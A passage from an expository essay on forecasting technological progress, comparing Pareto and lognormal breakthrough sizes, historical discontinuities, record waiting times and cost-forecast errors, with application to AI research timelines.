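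P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A lognormal always has a finite mean and variance.

Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found that university royalties, drug profits and start-up returns were closer to lognormal than to Pareto. Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, reached the same conclusion about German patents. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agreed that the distributions look lognormal overall but argued that the extreme tail is fatter than a lognormal's. They estimated the tail exponent α at about 0.6 to 1 for the financial returns to patents, and concluded that the variance, and possibly the mean, may not exist.

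A wide lognormal is hard to tell from a Pareto because it looks almost straight on logarithmic axes. A lognormal with σ of about 2.5 reproduces the 88% share that the top tenth of German patents hold. Its slope corresponds to an α of 0.7 at the top tenth, 1.1 at the top hundredth and 1.4 at the top thousandth, whereas a Pareto would keep the same slope throughout. But a sample of 772 patents has only about eight in its top hundredth and one in its top thousandth, so it provides very little evidence in the range where the two curves separate.

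A curved plot doesn't rule out a power law. Scherer and colleagues generated 200 values from a pure Pareto distribution and then let each one raise or lower its neighbours, as related patents do. The resulting plot curved as a lognormal's would.

The estimation method also affects the answer. Scherer and colleagues fitted a line by ordinary least squares, while Silverberg and Verspagen mainly used the Hill estimator, which sets 1/α to the average of ln(x/c) for all values x above a cut-off c. According to *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024), maximum-likelihood methods such as Hill's give much more weight to the smaller observations. Least squares may therefore do better when only the upper tail is Pareto. Both teams found an α below 1 for most data on returns, so the estimator does not explain their disagreement about the extreme tail.

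How much the dispute matters for forecasts depends on how far away the threshold is. The table below compares the running example's Pareto sizes with a lognormal that has the same mean (1 unit) and median (0.53 units).

| Chance that one breakthrough exceeds | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 in 58 | 1 in 43 |
| 10 units | 1 in 164 | 1 in 218 |
| 20 units | 1 in 465 | 1 in 1,560 |
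| 100 units | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 590,000 |

At one breakthrough a year, a century of records would probably contain none above 20 units under either distribution, so it would be little help in telling them apart. The choice of distribution doesn't affect the early forecast much. The chance of reaching the 20-unit threshold within five years is roughly 1% with lognormal sizes and 1.6% with Pareto sizes. The difference is much larger for a jump of 100 units. A forecaster mainly worried about such a jump needs to know which distribution is right, but that can't be determined from existing data.

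### Citations have a much thinner tail

Silverberg and Verspagen also estimated α for citations, using European and American patents and a smaller set of patents on CT scanners. Their estimates were about 3 to 5, which means that very high citation counts are extremely rare.

This gap affects a forecast far more than the choice between a Pareto and a lognormal. If the median breakthrough stays at 0.53 units, 1 in 18 breakthroughs exceed 20 units when α is 0.6, and 1 in 76 do when α is 1. The share falls to 1 in 108,000 when α is 3 and 1 in 154 million when α is 5.

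Citations carry some information about value. Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999), in *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation*, obtained value estimates for 964 inventions and found that patents renewed to full term had significantly more citations than patents that lapsed earlier. But there are large exceptions. IESE Business School describes a 2002 Coca-Cola patent on a system for carbonating drinks in the dispenser that received four citations in a decade but was in the top 1% of its technological class for economic value.

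Both findings would make sense if value rose much faster than citations. Suppose value were proportional to citations raised to the power k. A citation tail of α = 4 would then imply a value tail of α = 4/k. With k = 5, the value tail would be 0.8, in the middle of the range for financial returns, and each doubling of citations would mean 32 times the value. Citations would rank inventions correctly but greatly understate the differences in their value. The actual relationship is much noisier.

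Citations may also be a poor measure of technical contribution. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, compared patents' citations with their "persistence", a measure of how much of a patent's knowledge survives in later patents. Among leading patents on magnetic data storage, the two were slightly negatively correlated (−0.22).

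All these exponents describe raw value or raw citation counts, not the logarithm of capability, so evidence for very large steps on the logarithmic scale has to come from measurements of performance.

### Jumps in performance

The largest search for such steps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its research team last updated substantially in 2020. The team wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for judging whether AI might do so.

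The team measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a trend had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The team called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

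*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, of 38 trends, 20 had a discontinuity of more than ten years and 15 had a large one. Many of these discontinuities came from early or patchy data in which the previous trend was unclear. Only ten events, all described in the paper, produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, and they affected 12 of the trends.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme example. Over the preceding thousand years or so, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump that AI Impacts equates to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The jump is also large on a logarithmic scale, at about 11 doublings, compared with two in the preceding millennium.

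The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, equaled 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message. Before it, a message took more than a week by ship. But the cable worked for only about a month, and it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages over about 1,400 words. A huge jump on one measure may therefore have much smaller practical effects.

The superconductor YBCO, discovered in 1987, raised the highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance from about 30 kelvin to over 90. AI Impacts counts this as 140 years of progress, because the record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. After the discovery, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate the same gain would have taken ten years. The size of a discontinuity measured in years thus depends on both the size of the advance and how slow the earlier trend was.

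The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to around 400 years of progress if ship size was growing exponentially. Grace points out that warship sizes fit a hyperbola better. If the trend for all ships was similar, the jump equals 11 to 13 years.

Some jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop transatlantic flight crossed the ocean about four times as fast as the best liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. In the model's terms, the jump was a run of ordinary steps whose combined effect appeared all at once. An observer who tracked range and speed separately could have predicted it, but could not have predicted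 a giant step in a Lévy flight.

Large robust discontinuities made up only 1.4% of the data points but accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. In the running example, breakthroughs above 100 units account for about 6% of progress, so the trends that AI Impacts chose look more unequal than a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5.

The counts also suggest a heavy tail. The team found 88 discontinuities of more than 10 years, and 39 of these, or 44%, exceeded 100 years. In a Pareto tail that fraction would be 10^(−α), which gives an α of about 0.35. That tail is heavier than any of those for financial returns, and almost certainly too heavy. People remember and suggest the spectacular cases, so a collection like this one will miss many jumps of 10 or 20 years. Unclear early trends also easily produce large estimates of a jump's size.

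Park and Magee argued in 2016 that no known study had shown statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. They noted that when a technology improves quickly, a few missing data points can make a smooth curve look like a jump. AI Impacts allows for the time between data points, but its team judged robustness by eye rather than with a statistical test. The objection is strong for many of the smaller jumps but much weaker for nuclear weapons, where no plausible missing data point could account for the jump.

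### How common are jumps in ordinary technologies?

AI Impacts studied trends that someone suspected of containing a jump, and it describes its results as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this selection bias by using a list that wasn't compiled to find jumps. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's material on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous.

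Of the 50 technologies, 19 seemed to have a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. Sempere called the discontinuities in 12 of the technologies (24%) big. AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in 32% of its trends, so Sempere assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass the same test on closer study. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to 10%.

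To estimate the yearly rate of big discontinuities, Sempere measured how long each technology took to have its first one, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. The average was 88 years, excluding printing, whose jump came much earlier. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that will have a discontinuity at some point. If only a tenth of technologies ever have one, the chance for an arbitrary technology is about 0.1% a year. AI Impacts' average is also about 0.1% per trend per year.

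The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the assumption that a third would pass is a guess, and Sempere's figure starts in 1750 while some of AI Impacts' trends go back thousands of years. Sempere also acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. That rate of 43% is somewhat higher than the assumed third, but the sample is tiny.

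Even so, this is the best available estimate when a forecaster knows nothing else about a technology. It implies about a 1% chance per decade of a jump worth more than a century of earlier progress. In the running example, breakthroughs above 100 units arrive only about a fifth as often.

### Steps and flat periods

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers and car batteries, for a total of 804 technology-years. They thus avoided the problem of choosing cases because they contained jumps. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps.

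Performance typically stayed flat for some time and then rose in a step. The Step-and-Wait model, based on this pattern, predicts the size of the next step and the wait before it. The average step and wait differ greatly between technologies. On average, incandescent lamps improved by about 12% per step, with nearly 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, and copper and aluminium data cables improved by a factor of about 12 every five years.

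The model assumes that both steps, measured in the logarithm of performance, and waits follow gamma distributions, each with a typical size that varies from one technology to another. A gamma distribution has a thin tail, so the model has no giant steps for a technology whose typical step is known. For a new technology the typical step is unknown, and averaging over its possible values produces a power-law tail, just as uncertainty about a constant hazard does for waits. Sood and colleagues do not test whether a heavier-tailed distribution would fit the steps of a single technology better.

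The forecasts were tested by holding back the last five years of data for each technology and predicting them from the rest. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, with and without extra information such as the year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

| Forecast | Without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
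| Exponential growth (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 | – |

With extra information, Step-and-Wait was typically off by a factor of about 1.14, and Moore's law by a factor of about 1.35. Moore's law here means steady exponential growth at a rate fitted to the data, not a doubling every 18 months. Of eight methods, Step-and-Wait was the best or joint best for 10 of the 25 technologies, while Moore's law was best for one. But the two tied when Sood and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of the logarithm of performance.

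The no-change forecast, which does not model steps, came close to Step-and-Wait without extra information and easily beat exponential growth. A large part of Step-and-Wait's advantage may therefore come from predicting little change in the next five years. The study is good evidence that individual technologies progress unevenly and that a smooth curve is a poor short-term forecast. It is not evidence for a Lévy flight, which also requires a few steps to be far larger than the rest.

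Recording only products on sale also exaggerates the flat periods. A laboratory may improve a battery every month, but this measure stays flat until a company sells a better one. Sood and colleagues list as a limitation the assumption that no minor improvements occur between steps.

### Hanson's argument that AI is no lumpier than other fields

Robin Hanson, the economist whose growth phases Erdil used, has argued for many years that AI research will not produce a sudden giant advance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he explains why "lumpiness" matters for forecasts by contrasting what are in effect the single-event and equal-step models. If progress comes as a single lump with an average wait of two centuries, the lump has a half-percent chance of arriving each year. If it comes as many small advances and researchers are only halfway through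 them, they are much less likely to finish within five years than that rate implies.

Hanson's main evidence is that citation inequality is about the same in every academic field. Most papers receive few citations, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. If progress in AI depended unusually heavily on a few large advances, citations in AI research should be unusually concentrated. Hanson adds that the wider literature on innovation finds mostly small advances with an occasional larger one, and that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work. For example, the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human Go players, seemed to Hanson in line with 70 years of advances in computing.

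Hanson has also argued that one impressive result should not change a forecaster's view much, just as one large earthquake is weak evidence of how earthquake sizes are distributed. That is a fair point about any heavy-tailed process, but a long record without large events is weak evidence too.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from citations to capability. Financial returns from patents have a far heavier tail than citations do, so two fields with a similar spread of citations can differ greatly in the spread of what their advances achieve. In the power-law illustration above, two fields could share a citation tail of α = 4 while one had a value tail of 2 and the other of 0.8, if k was 2 in the first and 5 in the second. Hanson has considered a version of this objection, in which citations reflect only an advance's rank within its field, and thinks the similarity between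 fields would then be a surprising coincidence. But researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, and if that habit is the same in every field, it could produce similar citation distributions whatever the advances are worth.

Even if Hanson is right that AI is an ordinary field, ordinary fields can have rare large jumps. In the running example with α = 1.5, about three quarters of all progress comes from breakthroughs worth less than 5 units, so an observer would be correct to report that most innovation comes from small advances. Yet the chance of arrival within five years is about 50,000 times as high as with equal steps. Hanson accepts that larger advances happen once in a while, so the disagreement is about how often they happen, and we can't settle that by knowing where most of the progress comes from.

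The argument also concerns only the spread of dates around the expected date. In 2019 Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that depended on how fast research was moving and how much remained. Many small advances in quick succession can make such an estimate far too late, even without a single large jump.

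## How long are the waits between breakthroughs?

Hanson's many small advances could still bring a capability early if they came quickly, so a forecast needs the time between advances as well as their size. Yin and Wang measured the waits between new best results in 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
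| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Structural biology | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science (Kaggle contests) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science (TopCoder contests) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Theoretical computer science (MATLAB contests) | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
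| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Three regularities appear in all nine domains:

- **Heavy-tailed waits.** Starting from any attempt, Yin and Wang counted how many more it took to reach the next record. The probability density of this wait falls roughly as a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, so α is between 1 and 2.
- **Slowing accumulation.** The number of records in the first n attempts grows faster than ln n but more slowly than n.
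- **Clustering.** The longer it has been since the last record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. As a result, some tasks collect far more records than others, and the variance of the number of records grows as the square of its mean.

For example, if tasks average 10 records with a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation will be about 50 when the average reaches 100. If records were independent events, it would be only about 10.

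Yin and Wang compare the waits to the steps of a Lévy flight, so a long step is a long period without progress. They caution that power laws are hard to establish from data, and describe the fit as approximate. Short series make this harder, and the average AI benchmark has only 27 results, too few to trace a tail over more than about one order of magnitude. Researchers also tend not to publish failed attempts on a benchmark, whereas a contest website logs every submission.

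Differences between tasks can also look like clustering. If some tasks are easier to improve on than others, a long gap is a sign of a hard task, and another long gap will probably follow. An unknown constant rate has the same effect on a single forecast.

### What independent draws predict

In plain sampling, the natural comparison, every attempt is an independent draw, and the chance of no record in the next w attempts, after n so far, is n/(n+w). After 100 attempts, there is an even chance of waiting more than 100 further attempts, and a 1 in 11 chance of waiting more than 1,000. The expected wait is infinite. Krug remarks in *Records in a changing world* that records are predictable only with hindsight. Looking back is much easier because the record before the latest one came, on average, about halfway through the attempts up to the latest one.

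Even in this simple process, a few long waits take up most of the attempts. *Universal Record Statistics of Random Walks and Lévy Flights* (Majumdar and Ziff, 2008) calculates that the longest stretch without a new record takes up 62% of all attempts on average. *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* calls such sequences a simple form of punctuated equilibrium, the theory that evolution alternates between long stable periods and short bursts of change.

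Plain sampling thus matches the heavy-tailed waits, though with α = 1. It doesn't match the other two regularities, because it predicts only about ln n records, with a variance close to the mean, and, for a given n, no connection between the time since the last record and the time to the next.

A random walk, in which each attempt randomly changes the previous one for better or worse, comes closer to the data in some respects. Majumdar and Ziff's formulas give an average of about 113 records in 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 85, compared with 9.8 and 2.9 for plain sampling. Both the mean and the standard deviation grow as √n, so the variance grows as the square of the mean, as in the data. But the waits have a heavier tail (α = 0.5) than Yin and Wang found.

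### Radical and incremental attempts

Yin and Wang's own model treats a solution as a set of components. Each component has a score, and the solution's performance is a weighted sum of the scores. A new attempt takes one of two forms:

1. With probability p_r, the innovator makes a radical attempt and draws new random scores for every component.
2. Otherwise, the innovator makes an incremental attempt, which redraws one component and leaves the rest unchanged.

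Either kind of attempt becomes the new frontier if its total beats the best so far. A radical attempt has to beat everything at once, so its chance of success falls as 1/n, as in plain sampling. An incremental attempt starts from an already good solution and needs to improve only one part of it.

A simplified case shows how this changes the waits. Suppose innovators work on one component until they improve it and then move to a component that nobody has yet worked on. If the current component is better than a fraction x of possible versions, w attempts in a row fail with probability x^w. When x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of x^w is 1/(w+1). The chance that success comes on exactly the w-th attempt is then also a product:

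P(wait = w) = 1/w × 1/(w+1)

For long waits this falls as w^(−2), so α is 1 and the mean wait is infinite. But no wait can exceed n in a run of n attempts, and waits capped at n average about ln n, so n attempts produce roughly n/ln n records.

Records grow the same way in the full model, where innovators who build on the frontier break records at a rate of order 1/ln n. Yin and Wang show that the leading-order result is the same for any share of incremental attempts above zero, so even rare incremental attempts eventually produce most of the records.

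| Process | Records grow as | Increase in records from 10,000 to 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | ln n | 1.5 times |
| Symmetric random walk | √n | 10 times |
| Refinement of the frontier | n/ln n | 67 times |
| Constant chance per attempt | n | 100 times |

The simplified case depends on a supply of untouched components. If there are only d components and innovators keep returning to them, each becomes harder to improve, and the number of records grows only as d ln n. A field with no new components to refine would therefore slow to something like the pace of plain sampling.

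Yin and Wang tested two predictions about access to the frontier. One is that if refinement drives records, competitors should set more of them when they can see the best solution. The early MATLAB contests were fully open, while later ones hid solutions for the first two days. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed phases over the same interval.

The model also predicts that record holders keep an advantage in closed contests, because only they can refine the best solution. In the Kaggle data, the rate at which current holders set new records stayed almost constant over long stretches, while everyone else's fell roughly as 1/n. In the model, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cuts a record holder's rate by a quarter and an outsider's by nine tenths. Skill probably explains part of the gap, since the leading team is usually strong. The contests that switched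 from closed to open are better evidence, because the same competitors took part in both phases.

Automated research also has long stretches without a new record. *Organon* (2026) describes AI agents that search for better solutions to scientific and engineering problems and revise their own search methods as they go. On one mathematical problem, the record stood for 41 attempts, until the agent gave its workers the source code of the strongest other candidates. On another, it stood for 35, until the agent changed how much computing time each attempt received. A few selected cases like these can't show how often changing the search method fails.

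### From attempts to years

All these waits are measured in attempts, but a forecaster needs them in years. A wait of 1,000 attempts could last decades in a field that runs a few experiments a month, or an afternoon if software makes the attempts.

Let N(t) be the total number of attempts made by time t. Under plain sampling, the chance of no record between now and τ years from now is

N(now) / N(now + τ)

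A new record has an even chance of occurring by the time the total number of attempts, N, has doubled, however long that takes. The hazard rate for a new record equals the growth rate of N. If N grows exponentially at rate g, the chance of waiting longer than τ is e^(−gτ), the same memoryless wait as in Kortum's model. At 10% growth a year, the median wait is 6.9 years whether the current record is a month old or 50 years old.

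The heavy tail also disappears for other exponents. If the chance of waiting more than w attempts falls as w^(−α), and attempts grow exponentially at rate g, the chance of waiting longer than a time τ falls as e^(−αgτ) for long waits. A forecaster who applies Yin and Wang's α of 1.5 directly to years will expect far too many waits lasting decades, unless the number of attempts has stopped growing.

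*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covers 1,731 records in speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time, and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks. If attempts were independent draws at a constant rate, each gap between records would typically be about 2.7 times as long as the one before, and the tenth gap would be about 8,000 times as long as the first. In both data sets, however, the gaps in calendar time were roughly constant or grew slowly.

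Growth in attempts would explain this, but Erdil and Sevilla are sceptical because a modeller who can freely choose both the distribution of results and the rate of attempts can fit any series of records. This objection is much weaker where researchers can count the attempts, as in contest data. Refinement could also explain the pattern. If attempts come at a constant rate and the number of records after n attempts grows as n/ln n, the gaps lengthen only as ln n, which is slow enough to fit the data without any growth in effort.

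Growth in attempts is clearly too small to explain how often Olympic records are broken. Krug describes a model by the statistician Mark Yang in which each Games draws its athletes from a growing population. If the population grows by a factor a between Games, the chance of a record at each one settles at (a − 1)/a. Yang estimated a at 1.08, which gives a chance of 7.4%, or one record in an event every 54 years. Actual records came much more often. Later models assumed that athletes' typical performance improves steadily, which also produces a constant rate of records, even with a fixed number of competitors.

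Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, tested whether the calendar time between records is exponentially distributed in 171 record series from sport, games, biology and technology. They rejected an exponential distribution for about 35% of the series. For the rest, the fitted rates implied that the number of competitors was growing by at most 0.8%, and the researchers concluded that other factors must also be at work. The test has little power for short series, and some had only about ten records. It also left out the time since the latest record, although an unfinished wait is especially likely to be a long one. The results are therefore compatible with memoryless waits in many fields but don't rule out a heavy tail.

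Technological records tended to come faster over time, unlike those in the other domains. If attempts grew exponentially and each were an independent draw, records would come at a constant pace. Refinement predicts acceleration, because the number of records grows as n/ln n, where n is the number of attempts. If attempts double every year, the number of records nearly doubles too.

### When the growth of attempts changes

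A steady pace of records is compatible with very different prospects. The table below assumes independent draws and a total number of attempts that has been growing at 10% a year, so the hazard starts at 10% in every row except the last. In that row, effort triples immediately, which triples the hazard.

| What happens to attempts per year | Median wait (years) | Chance of a record within 10 years | Within 30 years |
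|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing at 10% | 6.9 | 63% | 95% |
| Stay constant from now on | 10 | 50% | 75% |
| Shrink by 10% a year | none | 39% | 49% |
| Growth rises to 20% | 5.5 | 76% | 99.5% |
| Triple at once, then grow at 10% | 2.9 | 84% | 98% |

When effort stops growing, the chance of still waiting after τ years becomes 1/(1 + gτ), a Pareto tail with α = 1, so waits are heavy-tailed in years as well as in attempts. The change is hard to notice at first because the hazard falls only from 10% to 5% over the first decade. If effort shrinks by 10% a year, the total number of attempts never quite doubles, so there is a 50% chance that no further record ever comes.

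A one-off increase in yearly attempts raises the rate of new records sharply but temporarily. The expected number of records over any period is the natural logarithm of the factor by which total attempts grow. Permanently tripling yearly attempts therefore adds ln 3, or about 1.1, records in the long run, mostly soon after the increase. The rate of new records stays higher only if attempts keep growing at a higher percentage rate.

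This matters for AI research, where software now makes some of the attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter that month were the highest since tracking began in January 2025. If an agent-workday produced as many attempts as a human one, total effort would be about four times what people alone supply. Under independent draws, a one-off increase of that size would add 1.4 records per problem. Under refinement, the same increase would raise the pace of records almost fourfold for as long as it lasted. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

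In both models, a pause in work delays the forecast by the length of the pause, provided that work then resumes at its old level and growth rate. No records are set without new attempts, but the existing record doesn't get any harder to beat. Work may also move to other lines of research. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced security restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the total number of attempts hardly changed.

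The largest change in timing comes when each advance raises the rate of the next. In the feedback model of Li and colleagues, equal-sized improvements shorten each average wait by the same factor, q, so all the remaining waits add up to a finite time:

average total = first average wait × (1 + q + q² + …) = first average wait / (1 − q)

With their illustrative parameters, the first wait accounts for 4% of this total if each advance raises capability by 10%, and for 59% if each one raises it tenfold. So when advances are large, most of the uncertainty is about when the next one comes.

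An observer could easily miss the start of such an acceleration. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest number of waits, n, that can distinguish a rising rate from a constant one:

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate, and z is 1.64 if false alarms and missed accelerations may each occur 5% of the time. With improvements of 10%, an observer needs about 29 waits, and by then improvements arrive roughly three times as often as at the start. This assumes that the observer knows both the initial rate and the exact acceleration to test for. None of the machine-learning benchmarks in Erdil and Sevilla's data had more than 13 improvements.

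### What counting records leaves out

A record counts as one event whether it beats the previous best slightly or by a factor of a thousand. In Majumdar and Ziff's random walks, the number of records has the same distribution for any symmetric, continuous jump distribution, including the heavy-tailed one of a Lévy flight. We therefore can't tell from the number of records in such a walk whether its jumps are heavy-tailed.

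Frequent records may also be mostly minor. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 14 years of contests like the MATLAB ones in Yin and Wang's data. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to 1, but the leaps varied much more in performance. If a capability needs a leap, the relevant wait is the time between leaps, and counting all records would greatly underestimate it.

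Records also leave out how everyone else performed. Berdahl and colleagues compared the course record of the New York City Marathon with the times of the top 100 finishers. The record fell by 15% in the race's first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. Over those decades, though, the spread among the leading runners first narrowed and then widened. In women's pole vault, four athletes set 48 of 55 records, so a cluster of records can reflect one exceptional career.

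Erdil and Sevilla directly modelled the sizes of improvements on machine-learning benchmarks, measured in the log odds of an error, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. The typical size of the t-th improvement falls as t^(−0.57). Total progress after many records therefore grows as about t^0.43, so doubling the number of records adds about a third to it. Even if refinement and growing effort make records come faster and faster, progress can speed up much less.

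Individual improvements vary widely around this trend. About 2% of them differ from the model's prediction by a factor of 7.4 or more, which fits a lognormal distribution with σ of about 1. The running example's Pareto distribution would put almost the same share of breakthroughs, 2.5%, at more than 7.4 times the median. The two distributions differ greatly only for much larger jumps. An improvement 100 times the typical size would occur about once in 2,000 under the Pareto distribution and once in nearly 500,000 under the lognormal. Even under the Pareto distribution, the expected number of such jumps among the 1,552 improvements in the data is less than one.

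## Do large breakthroughs average out over decades?

Progress that looks erratic from one year to the next can still be predictable over 20 years, because good and bad years partly cancel. The best evidence comes from the costs of manufactured products. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past costs alone would have predicted later ones for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. The forecast errors were about as large as expected from a model that has no giant jumps but lets the effect of a good or bad year carry over into the next.

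### A random walk with a trend

Let y be the natural logarithm of a product's cost. Each year it changes by a constant trend μ, which is negative if costs are falling, plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The shocks follow a bell curve with standard deviation K. A shock shifts the cost permanently, so the next year's change starts from the new level.

A forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. Each future year adds a variance of K², or τK² in total. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, because it includes the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. Extending the trend for τ years multiplies this error by τ and its variance by τ². The two parts add up to

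expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks | From the trend, m = 5 | From the trend, m = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 12 |

The figures are in units of K². When the trend is estimated from only five yearly changes, 80% of the expected squared error at 20 years comes from misjudging the trend and 20% from what happens after the forecast.

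Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting past dates using only earlier data. Each time, they used six years of costs to forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts in total. To pool technologies with different volatilities, they divided each error by the value of K estimated from the same six years.

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, so that n_t = v_t + θv_(t−1), where the v's are independent. For long records and horizons, this multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), a simplification given in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). At θ = 0.63 the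 factor is 1.9, and the model then fits the errors well at almost every horizon.

Part of this agreement is built in, since Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors. The correlations in the individual series average only about 0.25, which gives a factor of 1.5. Changing trends may account for the rest, although most series are too short to measure θ reliably. How fast the errors grow is more informative, because a single value of θ had to fit 20 horizons. If the effects of shocks faded very slowly (long memory), errors would grow faster than the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond had thought long memory plausible but found no strong sign of it.

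Their forecast for solar panels used 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to estimate a trend of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. By 2030 the logarithm of the price should have fallen by 1.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.03. That means a median fall of more than 80%, and a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013.

In the same model, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement across the 53 technologies, so a typical technology that improves by 10% a year has a K of about 0.096. If the forecaster knows its trend, the date on which it reaches a goal 20 years away has a standard deviation of about 4.3 years, or 5.9 with θ = 0.63. The running example gave 4.5 years for equal steps and 8.3 for Pareto sizes with α = 1.5. Typical cost histories are therefore closer to the equal-step model, though solar panels, which are more volatile than most technologies, have a standard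 deviation of about 9 years.

### Later forecasts of costs

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to experience curves, also called Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For 51 technologies, these forecasts were only slightly better than those that extended a trend in time, even though they used the actual later production figures. Cumulative production adds up many years of output, which averages out much of the fluctuation. By their formula, if production grows by 10% a year, the yearly growth of cumulative production varies only about 22% as much as the yearly growth of production. Cumulative production therefore follows a nearly smooth exponential, and the two methods use almost the same information.

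Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied the method to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to split water. They argue that the cost of an improving technology is predictable even when the innovations that will lower it are not. For comparison, they collected 2,905 projections by nine energy-economy modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, to about a fifth of their 2010 level, whereas the average projection implied about three quarters.

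These projections missed a very large change, which happened because costs kept falling fast for a decade, not because of one giant breakthrough. A forecaster who sees a prediction fail this badly should check whether it ignored an existing trend before concluding that progress has heavy tails.

Expert forecasts have not clearly been more accurate than forecasts from trends. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites 2021 work by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves predicted energy costs more accurately than experts did. More data doesn't always improve forecasts either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* forecasts whether a capability will advance in a given year. Adding twenty product indicators to four measures of the capability's own history made these forecasts less accurate in most of the 19 test years.

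Wright's law gives a cost for a given amount of production, so a cost forecast for a calendar year also needs a forecast of production. Wagenvoort (2026) finds that the usual way of fitting S-shaped growth curves underestimates how widely a technology will eventually spread. Hindcasts that use actual production figures don't reveal this error.

### Why moderately heavy tails fade

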